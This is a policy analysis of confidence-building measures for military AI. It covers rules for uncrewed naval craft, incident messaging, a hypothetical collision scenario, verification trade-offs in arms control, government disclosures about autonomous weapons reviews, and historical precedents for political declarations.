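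Some proposals also draw on prize law, under which European navies regulated the capture of ships in wartime. An 18th-century captain could be out of contact with his government for months, and an autonomous boat may also lose contact when its radio link fails. Governments controlled captains by setting rules in advance on which ships captains could attack, what markings they had to show and how to keep captured crews safe.

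Critics of any agreement on AI object that AI is software, so outsiders cannot see what a state has agreed to limit. Horowitz and Scharre reply that a rule about conduct does not require anyone to read the code. Shugart notes that a rival can observe where a craft goes, how it moves, what lights it shows, what it broadcasts and often whether it carries weapons. The rival cannot tell whether a person or a program is steering, or what would make the craft open fire. Rules for encounters should therefore cover what the other ship can observe. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, likewise expects more from measures about behaviour than from measures about capabilities. The United Service Institution of India's *Confidence-Building Measures for Responsible AI in the Military* proposes both kinds.

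The best-known idea for marking autonomous vessels looks weak by this test. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states use paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a craft is. But no one on another ship could check the claim, and Founders Pledge's account adds that many remotely piloted craft will probably switch to autonomy when someone jams their link, so the same boat could change category mid-voyage. Horowitz and Scharre also concede that operators have sometimes misunderstood how autonomous their own systems were. Markings would be more useful if they showed the other captain what to do. They could show that a boat has no crew, give a radio frequency that reaches its operators, and signal when it is out of control. CNAS (2024) recommended a signal for loss of control, and navies could borrow one from the existing rules of the sea, in which two red lights, one above the other,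 mean that a ship cannot keep out of the way.

Existing rules fit uncrewed vessels badly. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* notes that some require lookouts around the clock, which is impossible on a boat with no crew. The 2014 US-China memorandum on encounters at sea defines a military vessel by reference to other texts, and that definition seems to exclude uncrewed ones. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, planned voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and binding rules for 2028, but later postponed both.

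Shugart proposes amending these texts. The United States would first declare its own rules, together with allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. It would then seek small changes through the existing maritime talks with China, and only later a fuller agreement. Under that agreement, each side would, among other things, provide radio frequencies for contacting its uncrewed craft, keep nuclear weapons off them, and refrain from blinding the other's navigation sensors. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear rule at any time.

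The most sensitive measures concern weapons. Horowitz and Scharre describe a "shoot-second" posture, in which an autonomous craft fires only after someone has fired at it. A state could announce this policy on its own, and if every state adopted it, no autonomous craft would fire first. A stricter rule would require a person to authorise any use of weapons in a peacetime encounter. Under that rule, an uncrewed boat whose radio was jammed could not defend itself, but its owner would lose only a machine.

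Under the stricter rule, a human approves every shot, so a rival that trusts the rule will assume that an accidental shot was ordered. The more rivals trust the rule, the more a navy needs a fast way to tell them that a weapon has malfunctioned.

Rules of this kind fail when obeying them becomes too dangerous. Prize law required warships to stop merchant ships and protect their crews. Submarines in the First World War could do this only on the surface, where an armed merchant ship could sink them, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A missile boat that has to wait for the enemy to fire first faces a similar problem because, as Shugart stresses, the side that attacks effectively first usually wins in modern naval combat. This is a good reason to confine the rules to peacetime.

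Rivals can also exploit the rules. If a patrol boat always gives way, a few fishing boats can herd it out of an area. Shugart warns that a rival may provoke an uncrewed craft just to see how its program responds. The right to suspend the rules partly addresses these problems. Shugart also told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little by adopting the rules alone, because it would probably program its craft that way anyway. Even if China ignored the rules, there would be one less source of confusion at sea. This argument is convincing for avoiding collisions, where careful conduct also protects the side that practises it, but less so for a promise to hold fire.

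States could also declare some areas off-limits to uncrewed craft. Horowitz and Scharre note that the most dangerous places are disputed areas, where staying out can look like giving up a claim. They are more hopeful about places with a recognised line or buffer zone. The two Koreas have such a line, and in a September 2018 agreement they banned drones from a strip 10 to 15 kilometres deep on each side of it. In December 2022 five North Korean drones crossed the border, one of them reaching the edge of Seoul's restricted airspace, and South Korea sent its own drones north in reply. South Korea suspended the whole agreement in June 2024. The ban made the violation easy to recognise but did not deter either side.

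Horowitz and Scharre propose that states promise to keep humans in control of every nuclear launch decision and to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed submarines, fighters and bombers. A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want an automatic nuclear response, and so might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. They think cheating would do limited harm, since most governments would sign only if they were already doing what the promise required. In 2021 they knew of no state with an uncrewed nuclear launch platform. Russia has since tested Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead.

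### Messages after an accident

The OpenAI–Berkeley workshop proposed hotlines to help governments establish who or what had caused an escalation, and a shared record of incidents. The workshop left open which behaviour counts as an incident and why a state would report one. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has no enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

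For a message to be useful, both sides must settle its details in advance, starting with which events trigger it. If a state has to report "AI failures", it must diagnose its own mistake before it sends anything, which could take weeks. Events that anyone can observe, such as a collision, a shot or lost contact with an armed craft, make better triggers because the sender can report what happened without saying why.

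Watch officers should send the message, because they are on duty when ministers may be asleep. The officer who receives it also has to pass it on. The workshop's participants cited a researcher's view that people in the Chinese system try above all to avoid blame for mistakes, so an officer may be reluctant to bring bad news to a superior. If the agreement requires officers to acknowledge every message, acknowledging one is no longer the officer's own decision.

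The message can be short, giving the time and place, whether the craft is armed, whether anyone still controls it, and what the sender would like the other ship to do. The form should leave room for "we do not know yet". The Vienna Document allows 48 hours for a reply, which suits troop movements, but ships that have collided need an acknowledgement within minutes and an answer within a few hours.

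Both sides must also know that the message is real. In March 2022 a faked video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, and that June several European mayors held video calls with an impostor who appeared to be the mayor of Kyiv. The OpenAI–Berkeley participants expected future fakes to converse in real time, and expected forgers to release series of fakes between real events to build a false history. They recommended watermarks on AI-generated material and provenance records, which show where a file came from and who has changed it.

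A watermark helps identify a fake only if its maker adds one, and a hostile forger won't. On official channels, it makes more sense for governments to authenticate genuine messages than to look for false ones. They can use encrypted lines, codes agreed beforehand and a rule that the recipient calls back on a known number. Written messages in fixed formats, like those the risk reduction centers exchange, contain no voice or face to fake.

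### What governments would accept

At the 2024 workshop, UNIDIR asked delegates to give each idea two scores from 1 to 4, one for how politically acceptable it was and one for how much good it would do. Puscas calls the results illustrative because only some states took part.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
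| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses, for example in a joint declaration | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates rated as most acceptable a step that each state can take at home without committing itself to anything toward a rival, though the differences are small. They rated the joint principles that they thought would help most as less acceptable. Puscas suggests that some delegates gave the code of conduct lower marks because their governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons and think that a code would weaken the case for one.

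Many governments have published defence AI strategies or principles, as the Pentagon did in 2020. In 2019 the states negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Unofficial experts wrote the existing American and Chinese glossaries. Rival navies have yet to agree on rules for encounters with uncrewed boats, on markings for them or on notice of their deployment. Still, Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argued in February 2020 for US-Chinese measures that would cover military AI, citing the Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao argues from the Chinese side that rebuilding trust is the only workable path and that both governments must take small concrete steps.

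Critics fear that the talks become an end in themselves, since there are so many meetings and so few rules. Horowitz and Scharre accept that this sometimes happens, but think dialogue can be worth having for its own sake. Romansky counts eight international initiatives on military AI and autonomous weapons up to 2024 and regards their existence alone as a kind of confidence-building measure. But she also finds that several have stalled in arguments over definitions, partly because nobody has said what the talks should produce.

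Romansky looks to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 for a remedy. The Act sorts civilian uses of AI by risk, bans some and sets requirements for others, so developers know in advance which rules will apply. She draws from it four priorities for talks on military AI: turn principles into specific requirements, concentrate on risks, involve companies and other outsiders, and create an oversight body that gathers information. She also argues that three years of negotiating the Act built trust among the governments involved.

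The comparison has limits because the EU can fine a company that breaks the Act, whereas no one can fine a rival's navy. The Act also excludes military uses, and member states disagree about autonomous weapons, with Austria favouring a ban and France stressing AI's importance for its strategic independence. The Act's method may be easier to adapt than its institutions. Two militaries could list their uses of AI, agree on which are riskiest and attach one duty to each, such as giving notice or keeping a minimum distance. Romansky thinks measures based on exchanging information can work without verification, which is plausible for duties that the other side can see being carried out.

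### A collision in disputed waters

The CNAS workshop included a crisis game set in 2030. In the game, China held live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, the United States sent forces to support the Philippines, and both sides deployed large numbers of autonomous craft. Groups of players considered how different measures might affect the crisis. A smaller, imaginary incident makes it easier to see what each measure does.

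Suppose two uncrewed American patrol boats, each armed with a machine gun, are cruising a few kilometres apart at night near a reef that both China and the Philippines claim. One boat's software misjudges a Chinese frigate's turn, and the boat collides with the frigate. Two sailors are hurt, and the boat's radio link goes dead.

Without any confidence-building measures, an armed boat is against the frigate's hull and the captain has no one to call. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with uncrewed boats full of explosives, so the captain has good reason to fear an explosion. The frigate fires on the boat, and then on the second one when it comes to search for the first. The American operators know only that one boat has vanished and that a Chinese warship is shooting at the other, so they conclude that China attacked both. Within an hour, officers on each side are asking for permission to respond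 to an attack that no one ordered. By morning, Beijing has published video of its injured sailors and Washington has condemned the shooting, and neither can easily take back what it said.

A rule for encounters could also require the boats to stay a kilometre from any warship, show lights that mark them as uncrewed, and signal when they are out of control. This might prevent the collision. If it doesn't, the captain might learn from the lights that the boat has failed, but only if its software has detected the failure. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate, the boat will show normal lights until impact. The rule is more useful the next day, when both navies can compare their radar tracks against a shared standard.

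If humans must authorise weapons fire, the second boat does not fire back when the frigate fires on it, because its operators have not approved a shot. Under a shoot-second posture, it would have returned fire and perhaps killed Chinese sailors, and each side could truthfully have claimed self-defence. The frigate's captain still cannot know beforehand that the boat will hold its fire, but can see afterwards that it did.

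An incident message gives both governments information they lack. Suppose the United States is operating two armed uncrewed boats near a Chinese frigate, and one loses contact and hits the frigate. Losing contact with an armed craft triggers a message, so within half an hour an American watch officer reports: "We have lost control of a boat at this position. It has a gun and no explosive charge. We did not order an attack. Is anyone hurt?" Beijing has this explanation before the captain's report has passed up the chain of command, and Washington learns of the collision from Beijing's reply. The message alone proves little, since an attacker would send the same one. The Americans can make it more believable by withdrawing the second boat, a move the frigate can follow on radar.

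None of these measures settles who owns the reef, so China can accept that the collision was an accident and still say that the boat had no right to be there. The measures also cannot stop China's navy from keeping the wreck. In December 2016 a Chinese crew took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines, close to the ship that had launched it, and returned it five days later. Anger over injured sailors may also make it hard for Beijing to accept an apology. The measures help least if the collision was deliberate. In March 2023 a Russian pilot harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, apparently on purpose. The drone crashed, and Shugart doubts that any agreement would have prevented it.

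Shugart also expects both sides to set the measures aside in a full-blown crisis, partly because shooting down a drone is a way to show resolve without killing anyone. He describes it as a half-rung on the ladder of escalation. A government may want to keep that option when the alternative is to fire on a crewed ship.

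## How much can states reveal about military AI, and can anyone check it?

Rules for encounters at sea can work with little disclosure because each crew can watch how the other side's boats behave. Software tests and human review of targets happen out of sight, so a government needs its rival's help to learn about them. In helping, the rival may reveal something an enemy could use.

### What proof costs

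In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so checking compliance would sometimes require on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements and that neither came from a technical expert. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept, knowing that inspectors can also spy. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

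Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned this problem into a model of two bargaining states. State B could secretly build a new weapon. State A can respond with war or an arms race, or offer B a better settlement in return for restraint. In each round, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in the weapon. Investing costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, monitoring exposes the attempt with probability τ. B will keep its promise only if

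δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

*G* is what B gains by getting the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is the most A can offer as a reward. δ is the discount factor, a little below 1. The left side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat.

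In a hypothetical example with no discounting, *S* is 10, *G* is 60, λ is 0.1 and *k* is 1. The temptation is 6 − 1 = 5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so monitoring must catch a failed attempt at least 44% of the time. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum amount of access that B can safely allow. A's inspectors, checking a base for banned weapons, learn where everything else on it is, which would help A in a war. If B opens up too far, A does better by attacking or arming than by keeping the bargain. If the most access B can safely allow lets A catch only 30% of attempts, no deal is possible, even though both states would gain from one. An arrangement works only if what a state must reveal to show compliance harms it less than the assurance is worth to the two states together.

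In the model, distrust alone does not prevent agreements. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, B could open itself completely, and a deal would be possible however tempting the weapon was. Inspections in Iraq could reveal more than compliance. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

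Two of the model's assumptions matter for AI. First, monitoring in the model can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Real monitoring of military software would raise many, since a system that breaks a rule by malfunction looks much like one that breaks it on orders. Second, the model concerns promises not to arm, which a state must prove it has kept. A ministry that publishes its testing manual has made no such promise, so it can reveal as much as it chooses, and a rival can take whatever reassurance the manual offers. The trade-off therefore matters much more for a treaty that limits military AI than for voluntary disclosure.

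### Why software is a hard case

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. When they are hard to tell apart, monitors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. When it is widespread, monitors who look closely also learn about much else. Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves for both properties, some of them in several periods, and compared the results with the history of arms control.

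| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits are possible if monitoring is not too intrusive: battleships in 1922 |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Inspections are needed, and states can bear them: nuclear material | The "dead zone", where talks nearly always fail: drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

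Limits on a technology can become easier or harder to verify over time. In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators discussed a freeze on long-range missiles but reached no agreement, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos and space rockets had grown larger, so the two could be told apart by satellite. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. With satellites, verification became harder. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and in the talks of 1978 and 1979 the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that the Space Shuttle was not a weapon.

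Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign of a program's military purpose lies inside its code, and the same methods will be used in so many weapons and products that showing the code to a rival could expose all of them. The forecast is plausible, but it extrapolates from data that leave out technologies that only enable weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, and AI arguably belongs with these. They concede that states have had little to gain from limiting such technologies, so the lack of agreements about them is weak evidence about whether limits could be verified.

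Colin Kahl, in the Brookings exchange with Xiao, describes a "double-distinguishability problem". AI tools with military uses, such as software for cyberattacks, are likely to sit in both civilian and military networks, and a military drone that carries AI looks almost exactly like one that does not. The problem may extend to a single weapon. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), the same loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to crash into, may need human approval on one mission and attack by itself on the next. An inspector who took it apart between the two missions might find no difference.

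American sceptics conclude that arms control has nothing to offer in governing military AI. The National Institute for Public Policy argued in July that Washington and Beijing both make a "category error" when they treat AI as a class of weapons to count and cap (NIPP, 2026). It sees AI as a general capability, and the contest as one over chips, factories and talent. That is a good argument against a ceiling on "military AI", but not against rules of conduct, which set no such ceiling. Vaynman and Volpe, like Romansky, would rather manage behaviour than capabilities, but they admit that a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

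### What governments publish

Governments already disclose a good deal about military AI, and the amount shrinks as the information becomes more useful to an enemy.

National strategies are the easiest disclosure for states to make. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out Hegseth's January strategy in a memo whose first heading is "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The memo shows rivals where American priorities lie but reveals little about any system. On 19 October, UNIDIR published *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026) for governments that have yet to write a strategy. The guidelines cover the technical, legal and political questions that a strategy for security and defence should settle. Strategies that follow them could be easier to compare because they would answer the same questions.

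Outsiders can learn more from directives on autonomy, because these set out who must approve what. The best known is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the military must also test hardware and software, train operators to understand what the system can and cannot do, and give them controls that a trained person can readily understand. Britain published a directive on "dependable" military AI in 2024. China has issued position papers, but nothing comparable on how its armed forces approve a weapon.

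The United States has published its directive on autonomous weapons but does not make public how it applies the rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson, asked about reviews under the directive, said the department could not comment on any particular weapon. Little had changed by June 2026, when DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming". A foreign government can therefore read the directive without knowing whether any weapon has ever failed a review.

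CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised text since the deadline passed on 3 September.

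Revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons could change the meaning of U.S. assurances to other governments without changing any weapon. The CSIS paper recommends that the Pentagon treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system and redefine autonomous weapons accordingly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a lighter update and notes that the directive's definitions have spread into public debate, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February. If the meaning of "autonomous" changes every year, other governments will have trouble comparing one year's assurance with the next.

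Legal reviews are more sensitive. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but not to publish their findings. The United States never joined the protocol but holds reviews anyway. Outsiders mostly learn about the procedure. For example, ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that on 28 September 2026 Hegseth ordered legal reviews of anti-drone weapons to finish within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need. He also told the services not to repeat a safety review unless a material change had created a new risk. For software, much depends on whether an update counts as a material change.

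Disclosures about testing begin to show how a military behaves. Kahl, like Horowitz and Scharre, would have rivals exchange testing procedures but "not code". The most revealing recent look at American practice came from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, rather than from such an exchange. On 14 October 2026 it published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of the ten projects had identified risks in using them in operations. Four said that their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's own 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the ten cannot represent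 all the others. The office responsible for teaching the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

Incident reports are rarer still, and the good ones tend to follow accidents among allies. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. Britain's inquiry, published the next year, listed among the causes the Patriot computer's criteria for recognising a hostile missile, which were so broad that the aircraft fitted them. Publishing such a finding makes an explanation believable, but an enemy could also learn from it how to trigger the weapon. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings exchange, proposes regular reports that log each case in which an AI system's decision departs far from what its operators expected. Militaries could start keeping such logs for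 their own use now, but sharing them with a rival would be harder.

No rival powers are known to give each other access to military models or to the systems that run them. Outsiders learn about particular weapons largely from manufacturers, leaks and wreckage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues listed 26 AI-enabled military systems from nine countries using public information alone, but it is much harder to find out how the systems behave.

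### Disclosures that are expensive to fake

A government that tests its weapons carefully and one that doesn't can just as easily declare that they do, so a rival learns nothing from the declaration. A costly signal is an act that would be too burdensome for a dishonest government to be worth doing. Suppose being believed is worth 5 to either government, and opening ten years of test records to visitors is a burden of 2 for the careful one and 8 for the careless one, which would have to forge them. Only the careful government will open its records, so the rival can tell the two apart. If forging the records were also a burden of only 2, both governments would do it and the rival would again learn nothing, so the signal works only because the burden differs between them.

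In the 1990s the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between costs that a government pays in advance and costs that it pays later if it breaks its word. Staff, test ranges and budgets are costs of the first kind. If seven out of ten posts in an office for responsible AI are empty, that is a fairly believable signal of weak commitment, since a government has little reason to fake it. Laws create costs of the second kind, because breaking a statute brings trouble with Congress and the courts, whereas a defence secretary can rewrite a directive. In June 2026 senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. If it passed, American assurances would be more credible abroad, whether or not it improved safety at home.

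The watchdog's survey is also credible because the Pentagon did not choose the auditors' findings and would presumably have preferred better ones. States without independent auditors, a critical press or an opposition cannot easily produce such evidence, even when they are telling the truth. Coe and Vaynman also expect closed states to face a harsher trade-off, because inspectors there can discover more that the government has been hiding. China would thus have to give up more secrecy than the United States to be believed as much, which may help explain why Chinese officials want trust to come before checking.

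Physical changes to a weapon are better signals than changes to its settings. Vaynman and Volpe note that a navy could once disguise a metal warship as a merchant vessel, but only with changes that made it worse at fighting. Removing the gun from a patrol boat also limits what the boat can do, whereas a navy that announces its armed boat is in "human approval" mode gives up nothing, because it can change the mode back in a second. A possible middle option is a firing circuit that stays open until an operator's radio signal closes it, provided an inspector could see that no other wire bypasses it. Paper records are becoming weaker evidence, since language models can produce ten years of consistent, routine-looking test reports in an afternoon.

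Sun similarly writes that asserting human control is not enough, because in many systems the human's role has shrunk to formal approval. A military could show that its operators do more than this by publishing how long they spend on each target and how often they reject the software's proposals. But an enemy would also learn from the rejection rate how often the software is wrong. The American and Chinese pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions faces the same difficulty. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2025) observed that the pledge still needs details on implementation and verification.

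### What inspectors could check

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with an instrument that measured the neutrons coming from their warheads, without opening either missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that no comparable instrument exists for detecting harmful AI behaviour before it happens, and that interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing, does not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

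For weapons, CSET's *AI Verification* divides verification into two questions: whether a machine contains AI, and which of its functions the AI could control. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) proposes looking for the answers after the weapon has been used. A drone that reacts faster than any person could is probably operating autonomously. If several hundred drones adapt together to events, it is unlikely that each has a pilot, although drones following preset routes can look similar. Wreckage may hold flight logs, and a drone with no means of receiving commands must have flown on its own.

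Kallenborn's proposal draws on methods that investigators already use to trace drone parts, but nobody has shown that these methods can reliably establish who or what chose a target. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Kallenborn also counts the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. This evidence looks weaker than he suggests, because a crude autonomous weapon needs very little computing power. He himself mentions hobbyists who have built automatic paintball turrets at home. Forensic checks will therefore probably catch some users of autonomous weapons but rarely clear anyone accused of using them.

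The more developed technical work concerns data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways of checking three kinds of commitment in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but thought that physical inspection of data centres could often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency and proposes six layers of checks, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblowers, so that a cheater would have to get past several at once. Much of the equipment for these checks does not exist yet, and nobody has tested the rest against a state determined to evade it.

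Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of computation. Large clusters of chips are visible, use a lot of power and depend on few suppliers. Chips could in principle use cryptography to certify how much computation they had done without revealing what they had computed. Researchers have measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley stresses that this does not show that a whole inspection system would withstand a foreign intelligence service. He also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. A government that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have no reason to sign.

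Even under those assumptions, the problem can reinforce itself. A laboratory's reports of chip use, combined with satellite pictures, hiring and power consumption, may reveal when its next model is due. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warned that new technology could improve both monitoring and spying. So the inspected state hands over less, the other state grows more doubtful and asks for more access, and opponents of the agreement in both countries cite those doubts. Improvements in AI analysis speed this up, because a state must also fear what future software will extract from the data it shares today.

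This work has limited use for military AI, because an agreement on large training runs would miss most autonomous weapons. Training a frontier model takes an industrial-scale computing facility, but a program that recognises tanks can be trained on a modest set of chips and run on one small enough for a drone. Such an agreement would be more relevant to the large language models used in headquarters, though declaring a training run doesn't show whether a staff officer will later believe the model's output. Daley adds that algorithms keep getting more efficient, so a run below the threshold may in time produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch.

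An inspector cannot establish which program a drone is running without the owner's cooperation, or ensure that the program stays the same after the inspection. A digital fingerprint of the software could show, without revealing the code, that the version on board matches one registered earlier. But the drone's own hardware, which the owner built, would have to report the fingerprint. A matching fingerprint also would not show that the program was safe, and trials can miss the conditions in which it fails. No amount of access can prove that a state has no second, hidden programme.

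States have accepted such gaps before. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points to agreements without legal force, and even tacit cooperation, that restrained weapons. How much uncertainty a government can tolerate depends on what it stands to lose if it is wrong, and missing a breach of a rule about patrol boats is far less dangerous than missing a secret nuclear warhead. Daley recommends that the two sides start testing the tools together before they negotiate anything, perhaps through unofficial experts. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods of detecting nuclear explosions that later went into the 1996 test ban treaty. That work took two decades, and AI is developing too quickly to allow that much time.

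## What have political declarations on military AI achieved?

Because governments cannot yet inspect each other's software, most of their agreements on military AI are promises that no court can enforce. The main ones are a 2023 American declaration and the closing documents of three summits, held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, Spain. Governments have made similar promises about biological weapons, nuclear warheads and satellites, and some of those changed what armed forces did.

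### How a promise can work without law

A state that makes a political declaration tells others what to expect of it. If it later does the opposite, other governments notice sooner and put less trust in its next promise. A defence ministry can also turn the declaration into orders, which soldiers must follow whether or not the declaration binds their state under international law. Other states may then make the same promise, partly because they would otherwise have to explain why they haven't.

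Concern for its reputation stops a state from breaking a promise only if *p* × *C* is larger than *G*, where *p* is the chance that others notice a breach and agree that it is one, *C* is the damage to the state's reputation if they do, and *G* is what the state gains from the breach. A clear promise about something visible has a high *p*, so even a modest *C* may be enough. With a vague promise, *p* is close to zero, because the accused government can always reply that it did what it promised. A vague promise can still have an effect if a ministry translates it into precise orders.

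### Germs, warheads and satellites

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. He asked for nothing in return, but he gave up little, since his advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield and the country had nuclear weapons. The military had destroyed its stocks by 1973. Britain had proposed a treaty before Nixon's announcement, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that the treaty cover chemical weapons too. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

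Nixon's announcement helped to produce the treaty, but the Soviet government signed it and then broke it by secretly expanding its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992. Veterans of the programme later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating as well, which was wrong, but they had no way to check. Not everyone in the US government followed Nixon's order either. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that a CIA unit had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin.

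On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, more than 2,000 in all. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush urged Mikhail Gorbachev to respond in kind, and Gorbachev did so eight days later. Boris Yeltsin made further Russian promises in January 1992.

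A treaty would have taken years, and Soviet warheads were in republics that were about to become independent. Both governments wanted them back in Russia, and by May 1992 they were. Bush reported that summer that the American withdrawals were complete. But neither side let the other count its warheads, and Western estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal differed by thousands, so outsiders could not tell how much of it remained. American officials have since complained, without being able to prove it, that Russia never finished the cuts it promised for its ground forces.

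The American pledge on satellites was much narrower. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles fired from the earth at satellites. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the same pledge, including every member of the European Union. But Russia, China and India, the only states besides the United States that had ever destroyed a satellite, did not join, and most of the states that did join had never been able to destroy one.

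The pledge not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests is easy to check because private companies and radars in several countries would detect the debris within hours. No state carried out such a test in the pledge's first three years, but this is limited evidence that it works, since only four had taken place in the previous fifteen years. The pledge leaves out lasers, jamming and satellites that attack other satellites, so a state can keep it and still prepare to fight in space.

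In all three cases, the state that went first gave up something it had but valued little, and it specified what it was giving up. Germ stocks, artillery shells and missile tests are all easier to define than the responsible use of software.

### The American declaration of 2023

The US State Department published its declaration on military AI and autonomy in The Hague on 16 February 2023. Bonnie Jenkins, then the department's under secretary for arms control, invited all states to join (Reuters, *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military*, 2023).

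American officials then revised the text with allies. Under the February version, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced, endorsing states were to discuss how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI and keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither point is in the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which governments began to endorse that November, and leaving them out made it easier to sign.

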